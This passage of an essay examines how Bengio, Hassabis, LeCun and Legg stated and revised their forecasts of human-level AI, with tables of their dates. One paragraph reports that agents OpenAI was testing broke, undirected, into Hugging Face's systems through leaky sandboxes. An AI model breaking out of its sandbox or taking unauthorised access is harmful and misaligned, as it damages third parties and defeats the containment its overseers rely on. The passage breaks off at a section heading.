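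So Bengio could expect human-level AI fairly soon whether or not scaling was enough. Nobody would need a breakthrough if larger models continued to reason better, and someone might already have made one if they stalled. He relied on Hinton's argument that digital models can share what they learn, and concluded that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically become superhuman. This helps explain why he used the same range for human-level and superhuman AI.

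This is a good argument that human-level AI might be near, but a much weaker one that it will almost certainly arrive by 2043, because there may be obstacles that nobody can see yet. Bengio raised this objection himself in the FAQ, and his answer began "Very true". He wrote that there might or might not be a major obstacle ahead, and that with so much at stake it was wiser to be prudent. Prudence is a reason to prepare for an early date, but it doesn't make a late one less likely. A forecaster who gives late dates a chance of 5% or less needs some reason to think that no hidden obstacle could hold up the field for 20 years.

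Bengio argued that the field might overcome its next obstacle faster than earlier ones, because companies were spending billions of dollars on AI and several research groups were already working on the known shortcomings. Progress had also surprised him. He told Ford that the advances in speech recognition around 2010, vision in 2012, machine translation in 2014 and 2015, and Go in 2016 "were really not expected". A forecaster who repeatedly finds that progress is faster than he expected ought to shorten his forecasts. But all of those surprises had happened by 2018, when he still called guessing useless, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 must have been the main reasons he changed his estimate.

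His own research is harder to count as evidence, because inventors are poorly placed to judge how close their inventions are to working, and Bengio had reason both to hope and to fear that his method would succeed. In the August essay, he acknowledged that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his thinking and urged people on all sides, including himself, to avoid overconfident statements.

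### How independent he was of Hinton

Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached the same or very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". The order of events supports him as far as the danger is concerned. He spoke out in March 2023, and Hinton did not leave Google until around the beginning of May. (TIME at first wrote that Bengio had spoken out in May, and later corrected this.)

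Hinton tweeted "5 to 20 years" on 3 May, and Bengio's first known use of the same range came on 24 June, in an FAQ that directs readers to a talk by Hinton. Bengio may have arrived at the range independently, since 5 and 20 are round numbers that many people would choose, or he may have seen Hinton's range and found that it suited him. Either way, the agreement is weak evidence that the range is right.

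Bengio and Hinton also disagreed about what remained to be done. Bengio testified that Hinton thought researchers probably already knew the necessary ingredients, while he and LeCun thought some aspects of reasoning were still missing. Someone who thinks a discovery is still needed would presumably give a later or wider range than someone who doesn't. Bengio and Hinton both said 5 to 20 years, which suggests that neither derived the numbers from his view of the technology.

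### His dates from 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, University Affairs reported that Bengio believed superhuman AI could arrive in the next two decades, "or even the next few years". He had used nearly the same words about human-level AI in the summary of his Senate testimony nine months earlier, so he was probably repeating an earlier estimate. This version doesn't include a probability, and "could" is compatible with almost any probability.

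Summaries of Bengio's views sometimes give only the near end of his range. In undated show notes for an episode of its podcast ByteCast, ACM wrote that he believed AI could reach AGI in the next few years, meaning a machine as competent as a human in most tasks that we can evaluate. Since 2023, the near end of his range had been "a few years", so someone who read only the notes might wrongly conclude that he had shortened it.

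Bengio's forecast about harm has caused more confusion. Fortune (2025) reported on 1 October 2025 that he expected major risks from AI models in five to ten years and wanted people to prepare in case they came sooner. This is not a date for AGI, because major risks could come before or after human-level AI. He had argued in the FAQ that an AI could be catastrophically dangerous without surpassing people at everything, and developers might keep control of human-level AI for a while. In 2026, The Next Web repeated the five to ten years in *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, whose full headline ends with "within a decade". A reader who counted from the later article would put the risks several months later than Bengio had, and one who read only the headline would mistake a forecast of major risks for a forecast of extinction.

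In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism about AI safety had risen "by a big margin" because his latest research pointed to a technical solution for AI's biggest risks. This does not imply that he expects superhuman AI to arrive any later.

At Davos the same month, he said AI could perform most human tasks within five years, but progress could be slower if the technology runs into limits that nobody has yet seen, according to Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026). He added that even today's AI could transform economies without further scientific breakthroughs.

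The unseen limits make the same point as LeCun's hills. Bengio's Davos estimate has no latest date and no probabilities, so it is closer to what he told Takahashi in 2019 than to his 95% interval of June 2023. His earliest estimate has dropped from ten years away in 2019 to five, which makes him sound more alarmed, but the calendar date has hardly moved. Ten years from the Takahashi interview is June 2029, five years from the FAQ is June 2028, and five years from Davos is January 2031.

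In February 2026, The Singju Post (2026) introduced the transcript of another interview with Bengio by claiming that AI could reach human-level planning much sooner than many expect. Planning is only one of the system 2 abilities that Bengio had considered missing, and the claim can't be converted into a year because it doesn't specify a date that many expect. Bengio co-wrote a more exact definition of AGI in 2025, but no known forecast of his since the August 2023 essay gives both a range and a confidence level.

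## Demis Hassabis and whether his date moved

On 2 May 2023, the day after The New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google, Demis Hassabis said AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". Hinton and Bengio said publicly that they had given up a much later date, but Hassabis made no such announcement. In April 2026 he said his date had not really changed since he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, but six months later he said he was moving it earlier.

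### The statement of 2 May 2023

Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, quotes two predictions from Hassabis's interview at The Wall Street Journal's Future of Everything Festival in New York. The first was that "very capable, very general systems" would exist in the next few years. The second was that AGI, which he defined, when asked, as human-level cognition, could be a few years away. A system can handle many kinds of task without matching people at all of them, so the first prediction could come true years before the second. Hassabis also expressed more confidence in the first, using "we'll have" for the general systems and "could be" for AGI.

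The Fox Business headline *Google DeepMind CEO says human-level AI will be here* (2023) changed Hassabis's "could" to "will" and left out the decade. His range ends in May 2033. Its start depends on what he meant by "a few" years, but if he meant three, it is May 2026. He gave no probability for the range.

Hassabis explained his forecast by saying that recent progress had been "pretty incredible" and might even accelerate. The Independent called the forecast much earlier than previous predictions, but it was comparing him with other people, many of whom thought AGI was decades away, not with his own earlier views.

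### The 20-year plan

Hassabis explained where his date came from in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, transcribed on the website Versolexis. He said that when DeepMind began in 2010, he and his co-founder Shane Legg extrapolated the growth of computing power and the progress of algorithms, and "predicted it would take around 20 years". That points to about 2030. Legg was also publishing forecasts on a blog, but those record only his own views. No forecast by Hassabis from 2010 is known, so his 2030 date comes from his later recollection.

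The phrase "20-year mission" came from a Wired interviewer, who used it to describe DeepMind in June 2025, said the company was 15 years in, and asked Hassabis whether it was on track. He answered that it was "pretty much dead on track".

If Hassabis had expected AGI in about 2030 all along, then in May 2023 he was only telling a larger audience. His phrase "a few years, maybe within a decade" fits 2030, which was seven years away, but it also fits 2027 and 2033, so it is only weak evidence.

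A year that Hassabis named publicly in the 2010s would be a better test of whether his date moved. In Ford's 2018 interview, he gave milestones rather than a year. A Times Magazine profile of him at 42 quoted DeepMind's mission as "to solve intelligence and then to use that to solve everything else", which has no deadline either.

Hassabis's stories suggest that he did not always feel on track. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, published by McDowell (2026), he recalled that one of DeepMind's first systems went for months without winning a point at Pong, the simplest of the old Atari video games. Money was running out, and he wondered whether the company was 10 or even 20 years too early. At least for a time, he must have taken 2040 or 2050 seriously as dates for AGI.

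He also said at Stanford that he would have preferred to build AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that it would then have arrived "maybe 10 years later". This is hard to reconcile with a plan that has run to schedule. If commercial competition has brought AGI forward by ten years and it is still due in 2030, either the 2010 extrapolation already allowed for such competition or something else has gone slower than expected. It is unclear what would have gone slower, since he told Stebbings that most areas were ahead of where he had expected them to be.

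Most people probably first heard Hassabis's date in 2023, rather than that being the year he changed it. He didn't say that he had changed his mind, and chatbots seem to have surprised him less than they surprised Hinton or Bengio. He said at Stanford that the success with language of transformers, the network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, was probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years. But a surprise that big might be enough to move a forecast. He could have started with 2030, moved to a later date during the 2010s and then returned to 2030, and we couldn't tell from his recollection.

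### His dates in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz suggested to Hassabis that AGI was a couple of years off. Hassabis replied, "I think we're probably three to five years away" (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*).

That June, he gave Wired a later range. The interviewer took "dead on track" to mean that AGI was five years away, and Hassabis answered that there was "maybe 50% chance" of it in the next five to 10 years. This is ambiguous in the same way as the range Wired gave for Hinton. Fortune (2025) quotes Hassabis from the same interview as expecting an era of "maximum human flourishing" to begin in 2030 if all went well. He expected AGI to bring that era about, so he must have thought AGI was a real possibility by around 2030, though he was dating the era rather than AGI itself.

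Hassabis still gave the longer range in December 2025, when he told Axios that AGI could be five to 10 years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The Russian platform МирТесен's *Демис Хассабис* reports that he shortened this to five to eight years at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. МирТесен is a weak source for the exact numbers, but Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) also reports that outlets cited longer timelines from that summit and from Davos.

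Hassabis's dates then moved closer. He told Stebbings that there was "a very good chance" of AGI within five years, but when Stebbings asked whether this was closer than he used to think, he said, "Not really." *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, dates the five-year remark to April. In May he told the Stanford audience "20, 30 plus or minus a year", according to a software-generated transcript. He must have said "2030", because he had just called AGI "only a few years away". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) confirms this, reporting that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility.

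On 21 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal published a profile of Hassabis, which Mint also published as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He now expected AGI within two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said.

A forecaster's date stays fixed if his estimate of the years remaining falls by one each year. If he says "ten years" every year, the date moves a year later each time. The table applies this test to Hassabis, counting "a few years" as three. The last column shows how much time would have remained if his date had always been mid-2030.

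| Said in | His range | In calendar terms | Years to the middle of his range | Years to mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A few years, maybe within a decade | May 2026 to May 2033 | 6½ | 7 |
| January 2025 | 3 to 5 years | January 2028 to January 2030 | 4 | 5½ |
| June 2025 | 5 to 10 years (maybe 50%) | June 2030 to June 2035 | 7½ | 5 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | December 2030 to December 2035 | 7½ | 4½ |
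| February 2026 | 5 to 8 years (weak source) | February 2031 to February 2034 | 6½ | 4½ |
| April 2026 | Within 5 years ("very good chance") | By April 2031 | – | 4 |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | 4 | 4 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | October 2028 to October 2029 | 2½ | 3½ |

Hassabis's estimates in May 2023 and May 2026 were close, with the time remaining falling by two and a half years over those three years, but they varied much more in between. The middle of his range moved almost four years later between January and June 2025. It then stayed seven and a half years away until December, so the date kept moving later as time passed. By May 2026, the middle of his range was back at 2030.

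Some of this variation is noise, because people rarely update a round range like "five to 10 years" every six months, and the middle of a range isn't necessarily the speaker's median date. Even so, the December and April statements are hard to reconcile. A range that starts in December 2030 includes only four months before April 2031, so if he gave AGI a very good chance of arriving by then, five to 10 years was a poor description of what he expected. Either he moved his forecast between the two statements, despite saying "Not really", or he used the longer range loosely. Tom's Guide's wording, that AGI "could still be" that far away, is consistent with the second explanation.

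His forecasts therefore vary around 2030. All but two of the ranges include some part of that year, though the January 2025 range includes only its first few weeks and the December range only its last few. His forecasts still moved much less than those of Hinton and Bengio, who reported shifts of decades.

The October 2026 forecast of two to three years is different because Hassabis himself called it an update. Its midpoint is April 2029, about 15 months before the middle of 2030, and its latest date falls before 2030 begins. The size of the revision depends on which earlier forecast is used for comparison. The Wall Street Journal used the "three to five" years he gave earlier in 2026, which is equivalent to 2030 give or take a year, counted from that spring. Tom's Guide made the same comparison but also listed his December 2025 forecast of five to 10 years, from which the change is far bigger.

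Explanations of the update also differ. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to AI agents, systems that carry out multistep tasks with little supervision, while 澎湃新闻 points to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. Neither quotes him giving its explanation for the new date. However, he had told Axios in May that he was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical path, and that agents were "really happening now".

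### What he requires of AGI

Hassabis says the definition of AGI behind his date hasn't changed. He told both Kantrowitz and Stebbings that DeepMind had always defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. He told Stebbings that he uses the human mind as the standard because the brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible.

In 2023 the reported definition was only two words long, "human-level cognition". By January 2025 he had added two explicit demands:

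- Consistency. AGI should perform robustly across all cognitive tasks, whereas the models of the day were very strong at some and surprisingly weak at others. In 2026 he called such systems "jagged intelligences" because they could solve a hard problem and then fail at something elementary when a user changed the wording.
- Invention. AGI should be able to come up with new scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. A program could already play Go better than the world champion, but he wanted to know whether one could invent Go, or arrive at relativity with only the information that Einstein had.

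He later turned the second demand into something closer to a written test, though reports of it differ. In Free Press Journal's version, developers train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives the cut-off as 1901 and the goal as Einstein's discoveries of 1905. A system might pass one version and fail the other, so anyone using the test as a resolution criterion would have to choose between them.

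Whether any of this raised the threshold depends on which human "human-level" refers to. A machine that matched a typical person at everything would fail the relativity test, because hardly anyone could have discovered relativity. But Hassabis refers to what the human mind can do, which includes what Einstein did. On that reading, he spelled out in 2025 what he had meant all along. He told Kantrowitz that he had "always" used invention as a benchmark. That is another recollection, although the phrase "all the cognitive capabilities" supports it.

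Hassabis's standard is stricter than Bengio's, which requires AI to equal people at most cognitive tasks. If he raised it after 2023 and kept the same date, his forecast became bolder, because he was predicting more by 2030. A higher standard would also let him say later that a system many people called AGI didn't qualify because it had not invented anything.

The capabilities he thinks AI still lacks have changed less than his dates. In January 2025 he named reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a distant goal into smaller steps), long-term memory, consistency and invention. Fifteen months later he again listed planning, memory and consistency to Stebbings, along with continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. Kantrowitz quotes him in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy* as saying that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". He put the chance that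 AGI needed further breakthroughs at about 50/50.

This doesn't show that he was wrong to shorten his forecast in October. Researchers can make a lot of progress on planning or memory before anyone would call either problem solved. But if there is an even chance that AGI needs a discovery nobody has made, a one-year range seems too narrow. He told Stebbings that he had a probability distribution over the timing, but hasn't said how much of it lies between October 2028 and October 2029.

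### His interest in the date

Hassabis has long worked for a company that sells AI, and a near date for AGI may help it attract customers, investors and staff. In April 2023, a few weeks before the festival, Google put him in charge of its merged AI research teams. According to Bove, he told the festival audience that the current priority was to integrate AI into more products. He also depends on Google for the computing power that AGI would require. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* argues that this dependence gives Google more leverage over him than he might like to admit. It notes that he obtained a pledge when he joined Google that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military purposes, and that Google later abandoned it.

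He has also admitted to choosing words for their effect. He told Google's developer conference in May 2026 that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", and later told Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. He was talking about his language, not his date, but the same motive gives him a reason to favour the early end of his range.

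Hassabis has usually named later dates than some of his rivals. In January 2025, he told Kantrowitz that AGI was three to five years away. At the time, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was predicting that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal. Kantrowitz found Hassabis quick to criticise people who exaggerated AI's progress for business reasons. At Stanford, Hassabis said that some of his peers were "way too certain" and might have ulterior motives such as raising money, though he was discussing their claims about AI's effects on society more than their dates.

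This defence answers the charge that Hassabis says whatever would sell best, since he could have matched his rivals' earlier dates and didn't. It does less to show that his date is unbiased. His rivals were selling AI too, so giving a later date than theirs shows little. As a founder who once told colleagues "20 years", he also has a personal reason to conclude, 15 years later, that the project is exactly on schedule.

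The other half of the defence was that his date had stayed stable, and this weakened when he shortened his forecast in October 2026. By then he was less involved in selling products, having given up the day-to-day running of DeepMind in August to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, connects the change with delayed models and the departure of senior staff. Hassabis wrote in his announcement that he felt AGI was "close at hand" (AFP, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, 2026). A purely commercial motive would not obviously explain why he shortened his forecast after handing over the products, but he still held a senior post at Alphabet and ran Isomorphic Labs, which had raised $2.1 billion that May.

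## Yann LeCun and the revision attributed to him

In his Senate testimony of July 2023, Bengio wrote that he, Hinton and Yann LeCun had all revised their estimates and now thought human-level AI plausible "within a few years to a couple of decades". LeCun was an odd person to include, because he was known that year for arguing that chatbots had not brought AGI close. Bengio did not quote or cite anything LeCun had said on the subject.

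Some of that reputation comes from a separate argument about whether AI is dangerous. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, calls LeCun the only one of the three laureates who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. But someone can expect human-level AI in ten years and also expect it to be harmless, so we can't infer LeCun's date from his views on risk.

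### His dates from 2018 to 2026

LeCun told Ford in a 2018 interview that AGI might take 50 or 100 years, which would mean 2068 or 2118, but that he was not sure. This interview is the clearest record of his view before 2023.

In December 2023, while marking the tenth anniversary of Meta's AI research lab, LeCun told CNBC that he doubted AGI was near. He then explained on LinkedIn that by "not any time soon" he meant "clearly not in the next 5 years", and that a number of people in the industry thought otherwise, according to DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023). Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, had recently predicted that AI would match human intelligence within five years, so LeCun may have taken the number from the claims he was rejecting. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"* reports that he expected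 dog-like or cat-like intelligence to come first.

LeCun gave his longest known answer in March 2024, when podcaster Lex Fridman asked why he thought AGI was not coming soon. LeCun replied that its arrival would not be "an event", because nobody would discover a secret and switch on a finished machine. Researchers would have to build systems that learn from video how the world works, then add memory, reasoning and planning, and get everything to work together. He said this would take "at least a decade and probably much more", because there were many problems nobody had yet encountered (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

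In April he told an audience in London only that it was "gonna take a while" and would not happen the next year, contrary to Elon Musk's prediction (The Next Web's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024)). His next figure sounded shorter, as he told the Financial Times in May that his plan for human-level AI could take 10 years, according to OODA Loop's summary of the interview.

In October 2024, TechCrunch's *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* reported on a talk in which LeCun said that human-level AI could be "years to decades" away, and that it would take years "before we can get everything here to work, if not a decade". The second estimate is for the parts of his own proposed design. Getting them to work might not be enough to match a person, though the headline equates the two.

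LeCun reportedly also said in 2024 that human-level AI would arrive "quite possibly within a decade", and that his view differed little from Altman's or Hassabis's. That remark is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the Fridman transcript.

LeCun's most recent known timeline comes from a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026. He said that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path, "but not yet at human intelligence" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He thought the problem was almost certainly much harder than it looked, as it had been throughout the 70-year history of AI.

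| Said in | Statement | In calendar terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50 years or 100 | 2068 or 2118 |
| December 2023 | "Clearly not in the next 5 years" | After December 2028 |
| March 2024 | "At least a decade and probably much more" | After March 2034, probably long after |
| May 2024 | Could take 10 years (summary) | Around May 2034 |
| October 2024 | "Years to decades" | Open at both ends |
| 2024 (second-hand) | "Quite possibly within a decade" | By some time in 2034 |
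| April 2026 | At best on a good path in five years | After April 2031 |

Most of these statements are compatible. In December 2023 LeCun ruled out the next five years but gave no latest date, so his rough guess of ten years in May 2024 doesn't contradict it. Both also fit Hinton's range of May 2028 to May 2043. LeCun's five-year exclusion removes only the first seven months of that range, and his ten-year guess falls in its earlier half.

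LeCun's answer to Fridman is harder to reconcile with his other statements. If human-level AI will take until at least March 2034, and probably much longer, it can't also "quite possibly" arrive by the end of that year. LeCun may have changed his mind within a few months. More likely, he was using "a decade" loosely, to mean a long time when asked why AGI was not imminent and a manageable time when describing his own research programme.

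In both December 2023 and April 2026, LeCun ruled out AGI within the next five years. The earliest date he would consider therefore moved from the end of 2028 to the spring of 2031, but his forecast may not have changed. Someone who had expected AGI in 2045 all along could truthfully rule out the next five years every year until 2040.

### Whether Bengio was right about him

LeCun's recorded dates did get earlier. His 2068 date was 44 years away in 2024, but that year he said AGI could take ten. Both estimates were recorded when he made them, whereas Hinton and Bengio recalled their earlier estimates when describing how their views had changed. LeCun's revision is therefore fairly well documented, although he has a reputation for not revising and didn't present it as a revision. Its size is uncertain because he was unsure in 2018, and in 2024 he was describing a plan that "could" take ten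 years.

The record does not show that LeCun had already revised his forecast by July 2023. Bengio may have known LeCun's view from private conversation, since the two had been colleagues for decades. He may also have meant only that LeCun would not call the range implausible, which is a much weaker claim than saying that LeCun agreed with the forecast.

The far end of Bengio's range fits LeCun better than the near end, because less than five months later LeCun said that AGI was clearly not coming in the next five years. The range Bengio gave for all three laureates that December, a few years to a few decades, is close to the "years to decades" that LeCun himself used ten months later.

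LeCun also told Fridman that for 12 or 15 years he had heard people claim that AGI was just around the corner, and that he had known at the time that they were wrong. This doesn't contradict Bengio, because a researcher can reject every claim that AGI is imminent and still bring his own date forward from 2068 to the 2030s.

### A forecast of method

LeCun's ten-year guess depends on a change of method. He thinks human-level AI requires a world model, a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. An AI with a good world model can plan by predicting the results of different sequences of actions and choosing the one that comes closest to its goal. TechCrunch compares this to looking at a messy bedroom and seeing, without having to experiment, that picking up the clothes would help.

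Nine months before ChatGPT's release, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) presented his proposal that world models may be the key to human-level AI. By April 2024 he was calling large language models "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the way there. His opinion about how to reach human-level AI has therefore changed much less than his predictions of when it will arrive.

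Two people can expect AGI by the same date and disagree almost completely about how it will be built. Suppose Ben and Clara each give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2034. Ben assigns 40 of those percentage points to larger language models and 10 to some new architecture, while Clara assigns 5 to larger language models and 45 to a new architecture. Their answers to a survey about dates alone would be identical. Then both learn that no new architecture will work before 2035. Ben removes 10 of his 100 points, which leaves 40 out of 90, or 44%. Clara removes 45, which leaves 5 out of 55, or 9%.

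LeCun's position resembles Clara's, but he puts even less weight on language models. If he did tell people in 2024 that he and Altman differed little, he could have been right that their dates were close while believing that OpenAI's method would fail.

LeCun's condition also differs from the kind that voids a forecast, such as Anna Roth's exception for chip rationing, because it is itself a prediction that human-level AI will not arrive without a new architecture. If scaled-up language models reached human-level AI in 2033, his ten-year guess would look good but his prediction about the method would be wrong, so the two need to be scored separately.

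Hassabis is somewhere between the two invented forecasters. At Davos in January 2026 he gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, though not with models built exactly like today's (Fortune, 2026). His public argument with LeCun the month before was about vocabulary. LeCun had called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS", and Hassabis replied that he was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). LeCun's point is that human intelligence is highly specialised, so a machine that matched it wouldn't be general either. In an October 2024 lecture he said of the term AGI, "I hate that term," and proposed "advanced machine intelligence" instead (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). LeCun doesn't doubt that machines will one day equal people in every domain.

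At Davos in January 2025, LeCun also predicted that a new kind of AI would emerge within three to five years, which means between January 2028 and January 2030 (World Economic Forum podcast transcript). He has reportedly gone further and said that language models will be largely obsolete within five years. Neither prediction is a date for human-level AI, since a new architecture could replace language models long before it matched people.

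The obsolescence claim would be hard to score without agreed definitions. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says that some systems have a language model produce many candidate answers and a second network pick the best, and that he no longer considers these pure language models. If the leading systems of 2030 combine a central language model with a lot of search and planning, he could say that pure language models had disappeared, while his critics could cite the same systems as evidence that language models had succeeded.

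### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) to build world models. The Paris-based company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, a former head of engineering at Meta's research lab, runs the company. It plans applications in robotics, health care and industrial process control.

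LeCun now has a financial interest in the claim that language models will fall short. But he had already made that claim as a senior employee of Meta, which was spending billions on its own language models, so the interest can't explain why he first believed it, though it may make him slower to change his mind.

LeCun has also softened his criticism of language models at least once. At Brown in April 2026, he dismissed the industry's bet that they would reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". Observer reports that in June, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, he allowed that better language models could be one path to it, but called it "kind of a slow way".

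### His argument against language models

LeCun's main technical argument is about what a network can predict. A language model can't know which word comes next, but it can give a probability to each possible word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. He told Manyika that a system must therefore learn a simplified description of what it sees, leave out the details it can't predict, and make predictions about that description. Physicists do this when they calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature without following each molecule.

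LeCun's own design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains two networks together. One turns the input into a simplified description, and the other predicts the description of what is missing or comes next. Training can fail if the first network produces the same description for every input, because the second network's predictions are then always perfect even though the system has learned nothing.

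LeCun also argues that text holds too little information. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) estimated that a large language model had trained on about 20 trillion bytes of text. He also estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has seen about 1,100 trillion bytes, more than 50 times as much as the model.

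By February 2026 his numbers had changed. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that he told a summit in India that public internet text came to about 100 trillion bytes, roughly what a child sees in four years. The child's advantage in data had gone from more than 50 to 1 to about even, partly because he had cut his estimate for the child by a factor of ten. Without that advantage, he has to argue that visual data is better suited to learning how the world works. That may be true, but people blind from birth receive almost no visual data and still develop human intelligence.

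LeCun's examples from the physical world are stronger, and language models' success with exams and programming doesn't refute them. A 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and LeCun pointed out in India that no robot could do what a cat can do.

### The evidence of 2026

LeCun conceded to Wired that language models were "becoming really good at generating code" and would probably become useful in many more areas, but said this would not lead to human-level intelligence (The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). In India, he said the models are strong in code, mathematics and law because language supports reasoning in those fields.

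AI agents are a bigger problem for him. He said in February that agents could not exist without predicting the consequences of their actions, and that language models could not do this. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke, without anyone directing them, into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an attack takes many steps, each depending on the success of the one before. This counts against what he said in February, because either the agents could predict consequences well enough to carry out the attack, at least inside computers, or an agent can accomplish a great deal without such predictions.

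When Forlini asked him about the incident, LeCun blamed leaky and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain the agents, and said that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". That answer addresses who was at fault, but not how capable the agents were. He could have drawn a better reply from his lecture at Brown three months before the attack, where he warned that a system that acts without being able to predict the results might be dangerous. Agents could succeed at a break-in and still be poor at predicting anything else.

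In May he proposed judging intelligence by the ability to solve new problems without prior training, a more demanding test than accumulated skill. He paraphrased the psychologist Jean Piaget, "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know," and said that current language models lacked it (The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*). That test now supports his position less well, since the best models' scores on tests of unfamiliar puzzles rose steeply during 2026. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, took a middle position that month. He said he would probably have called the current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

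How much all this weakens LeCun's forecast depends on what "human-level" includes. He means a system with all the capabilities of people, and progress in software is weak evidence of whether a language model could run a household robot. Bengio's 2023 definition requires only that a system can do most cognitive tasks. A language model might meet that definition without understanding the physical world as well as a cat does, and LeCun and Bengio would then disagree about whether AI had reached human level.

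Because language models are skilled at programming, researchers could also use them to find and build the architecture that LeCun thinks is missing. His image of an off-ramp leaves out this possibility. In that case, human-level AI would need a world model, as he says, but language models would still have helped researchers reach it.

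## Researchers who kept the dates they had already given

Hinton and Bengio's accounts of changing their minds in 2023 rely heavily on memory. A few other researchers had published dates long before GPT-4, so anyone can look up what they expected. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has the longest record of predictions. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who directs the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, also had views on record.

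A forecaster who kept the same date after GPT-4 may have expected that kind of progress all along. He may also have ignored it, or his forecast may have been too vague for any evidence to change it. The date is the same in all these cases, so we have to look at what else he predicted and why.

### Shane Legg's 2028

Legg's earliest known forecast is from 2009. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reported that Legg had predicted on his blog that human-level AI would arrive around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 2018 to 2036. Al Fin thought such predictions were likely to be wrong, so he had no reason to make this one look better than it was.

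| Said in | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Around 2025 to 2028; 90% interval 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011, interview | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| December 2011, blog | Log-normal curve with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025 |
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 |
| 2023 (second-hand) | 80% within 13 years, or by 2036 |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 for "minimal AGI" |

Both 2011 forecasts assumed that no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, would interrupt progress.

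The middle of Legg's forecast has barely moved in 16 years, but he has given later dates a higher probability. In 2009 he gave about a 5% chance that AGI would arrive after 2036, assuming he split the probability outside his interval evenly between earlier and later dates. If the second-hand report from 2023 is right, he had raised that chance to 20%.

Legg's two forecasts from 2011 are also inconsistent with each other. A log-normal curve has a long tail of late dates, so its mean is later than its mode, the most likely date. The ratio of the mean to the mode, both counted in years from the day of the forecast, equals e^(1.5σ²), where σ measures the curve's spread. Legg's mean was about 16.5 years away and his mode about 13.5, so σ is roughly 0.37. The curve then has a median in 2027 and reaches 90% in 2036, 14 years before the 90% date he gave in the interview. He probably cared much more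 about the middle of the curve than about its tail.

A researcher can also keep the same date and still have changed their mind, because each year without AGI should lower the chance of it arriving by that date. If we remove the years that had passed by October 2023 from the December 2011 curve and rescale the rest, the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is about 50%, which is what Legg said that month. The same calculation with a curve fitted to his 2011 interview answers gives about 30%. By December 2025 the two figures fall to about 35% and 20%, but he still said 50%. By then, at least, he must have been more optimistic about the next three years than either of his 2011 forecasts implied.

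### Whether Legg expected this progress

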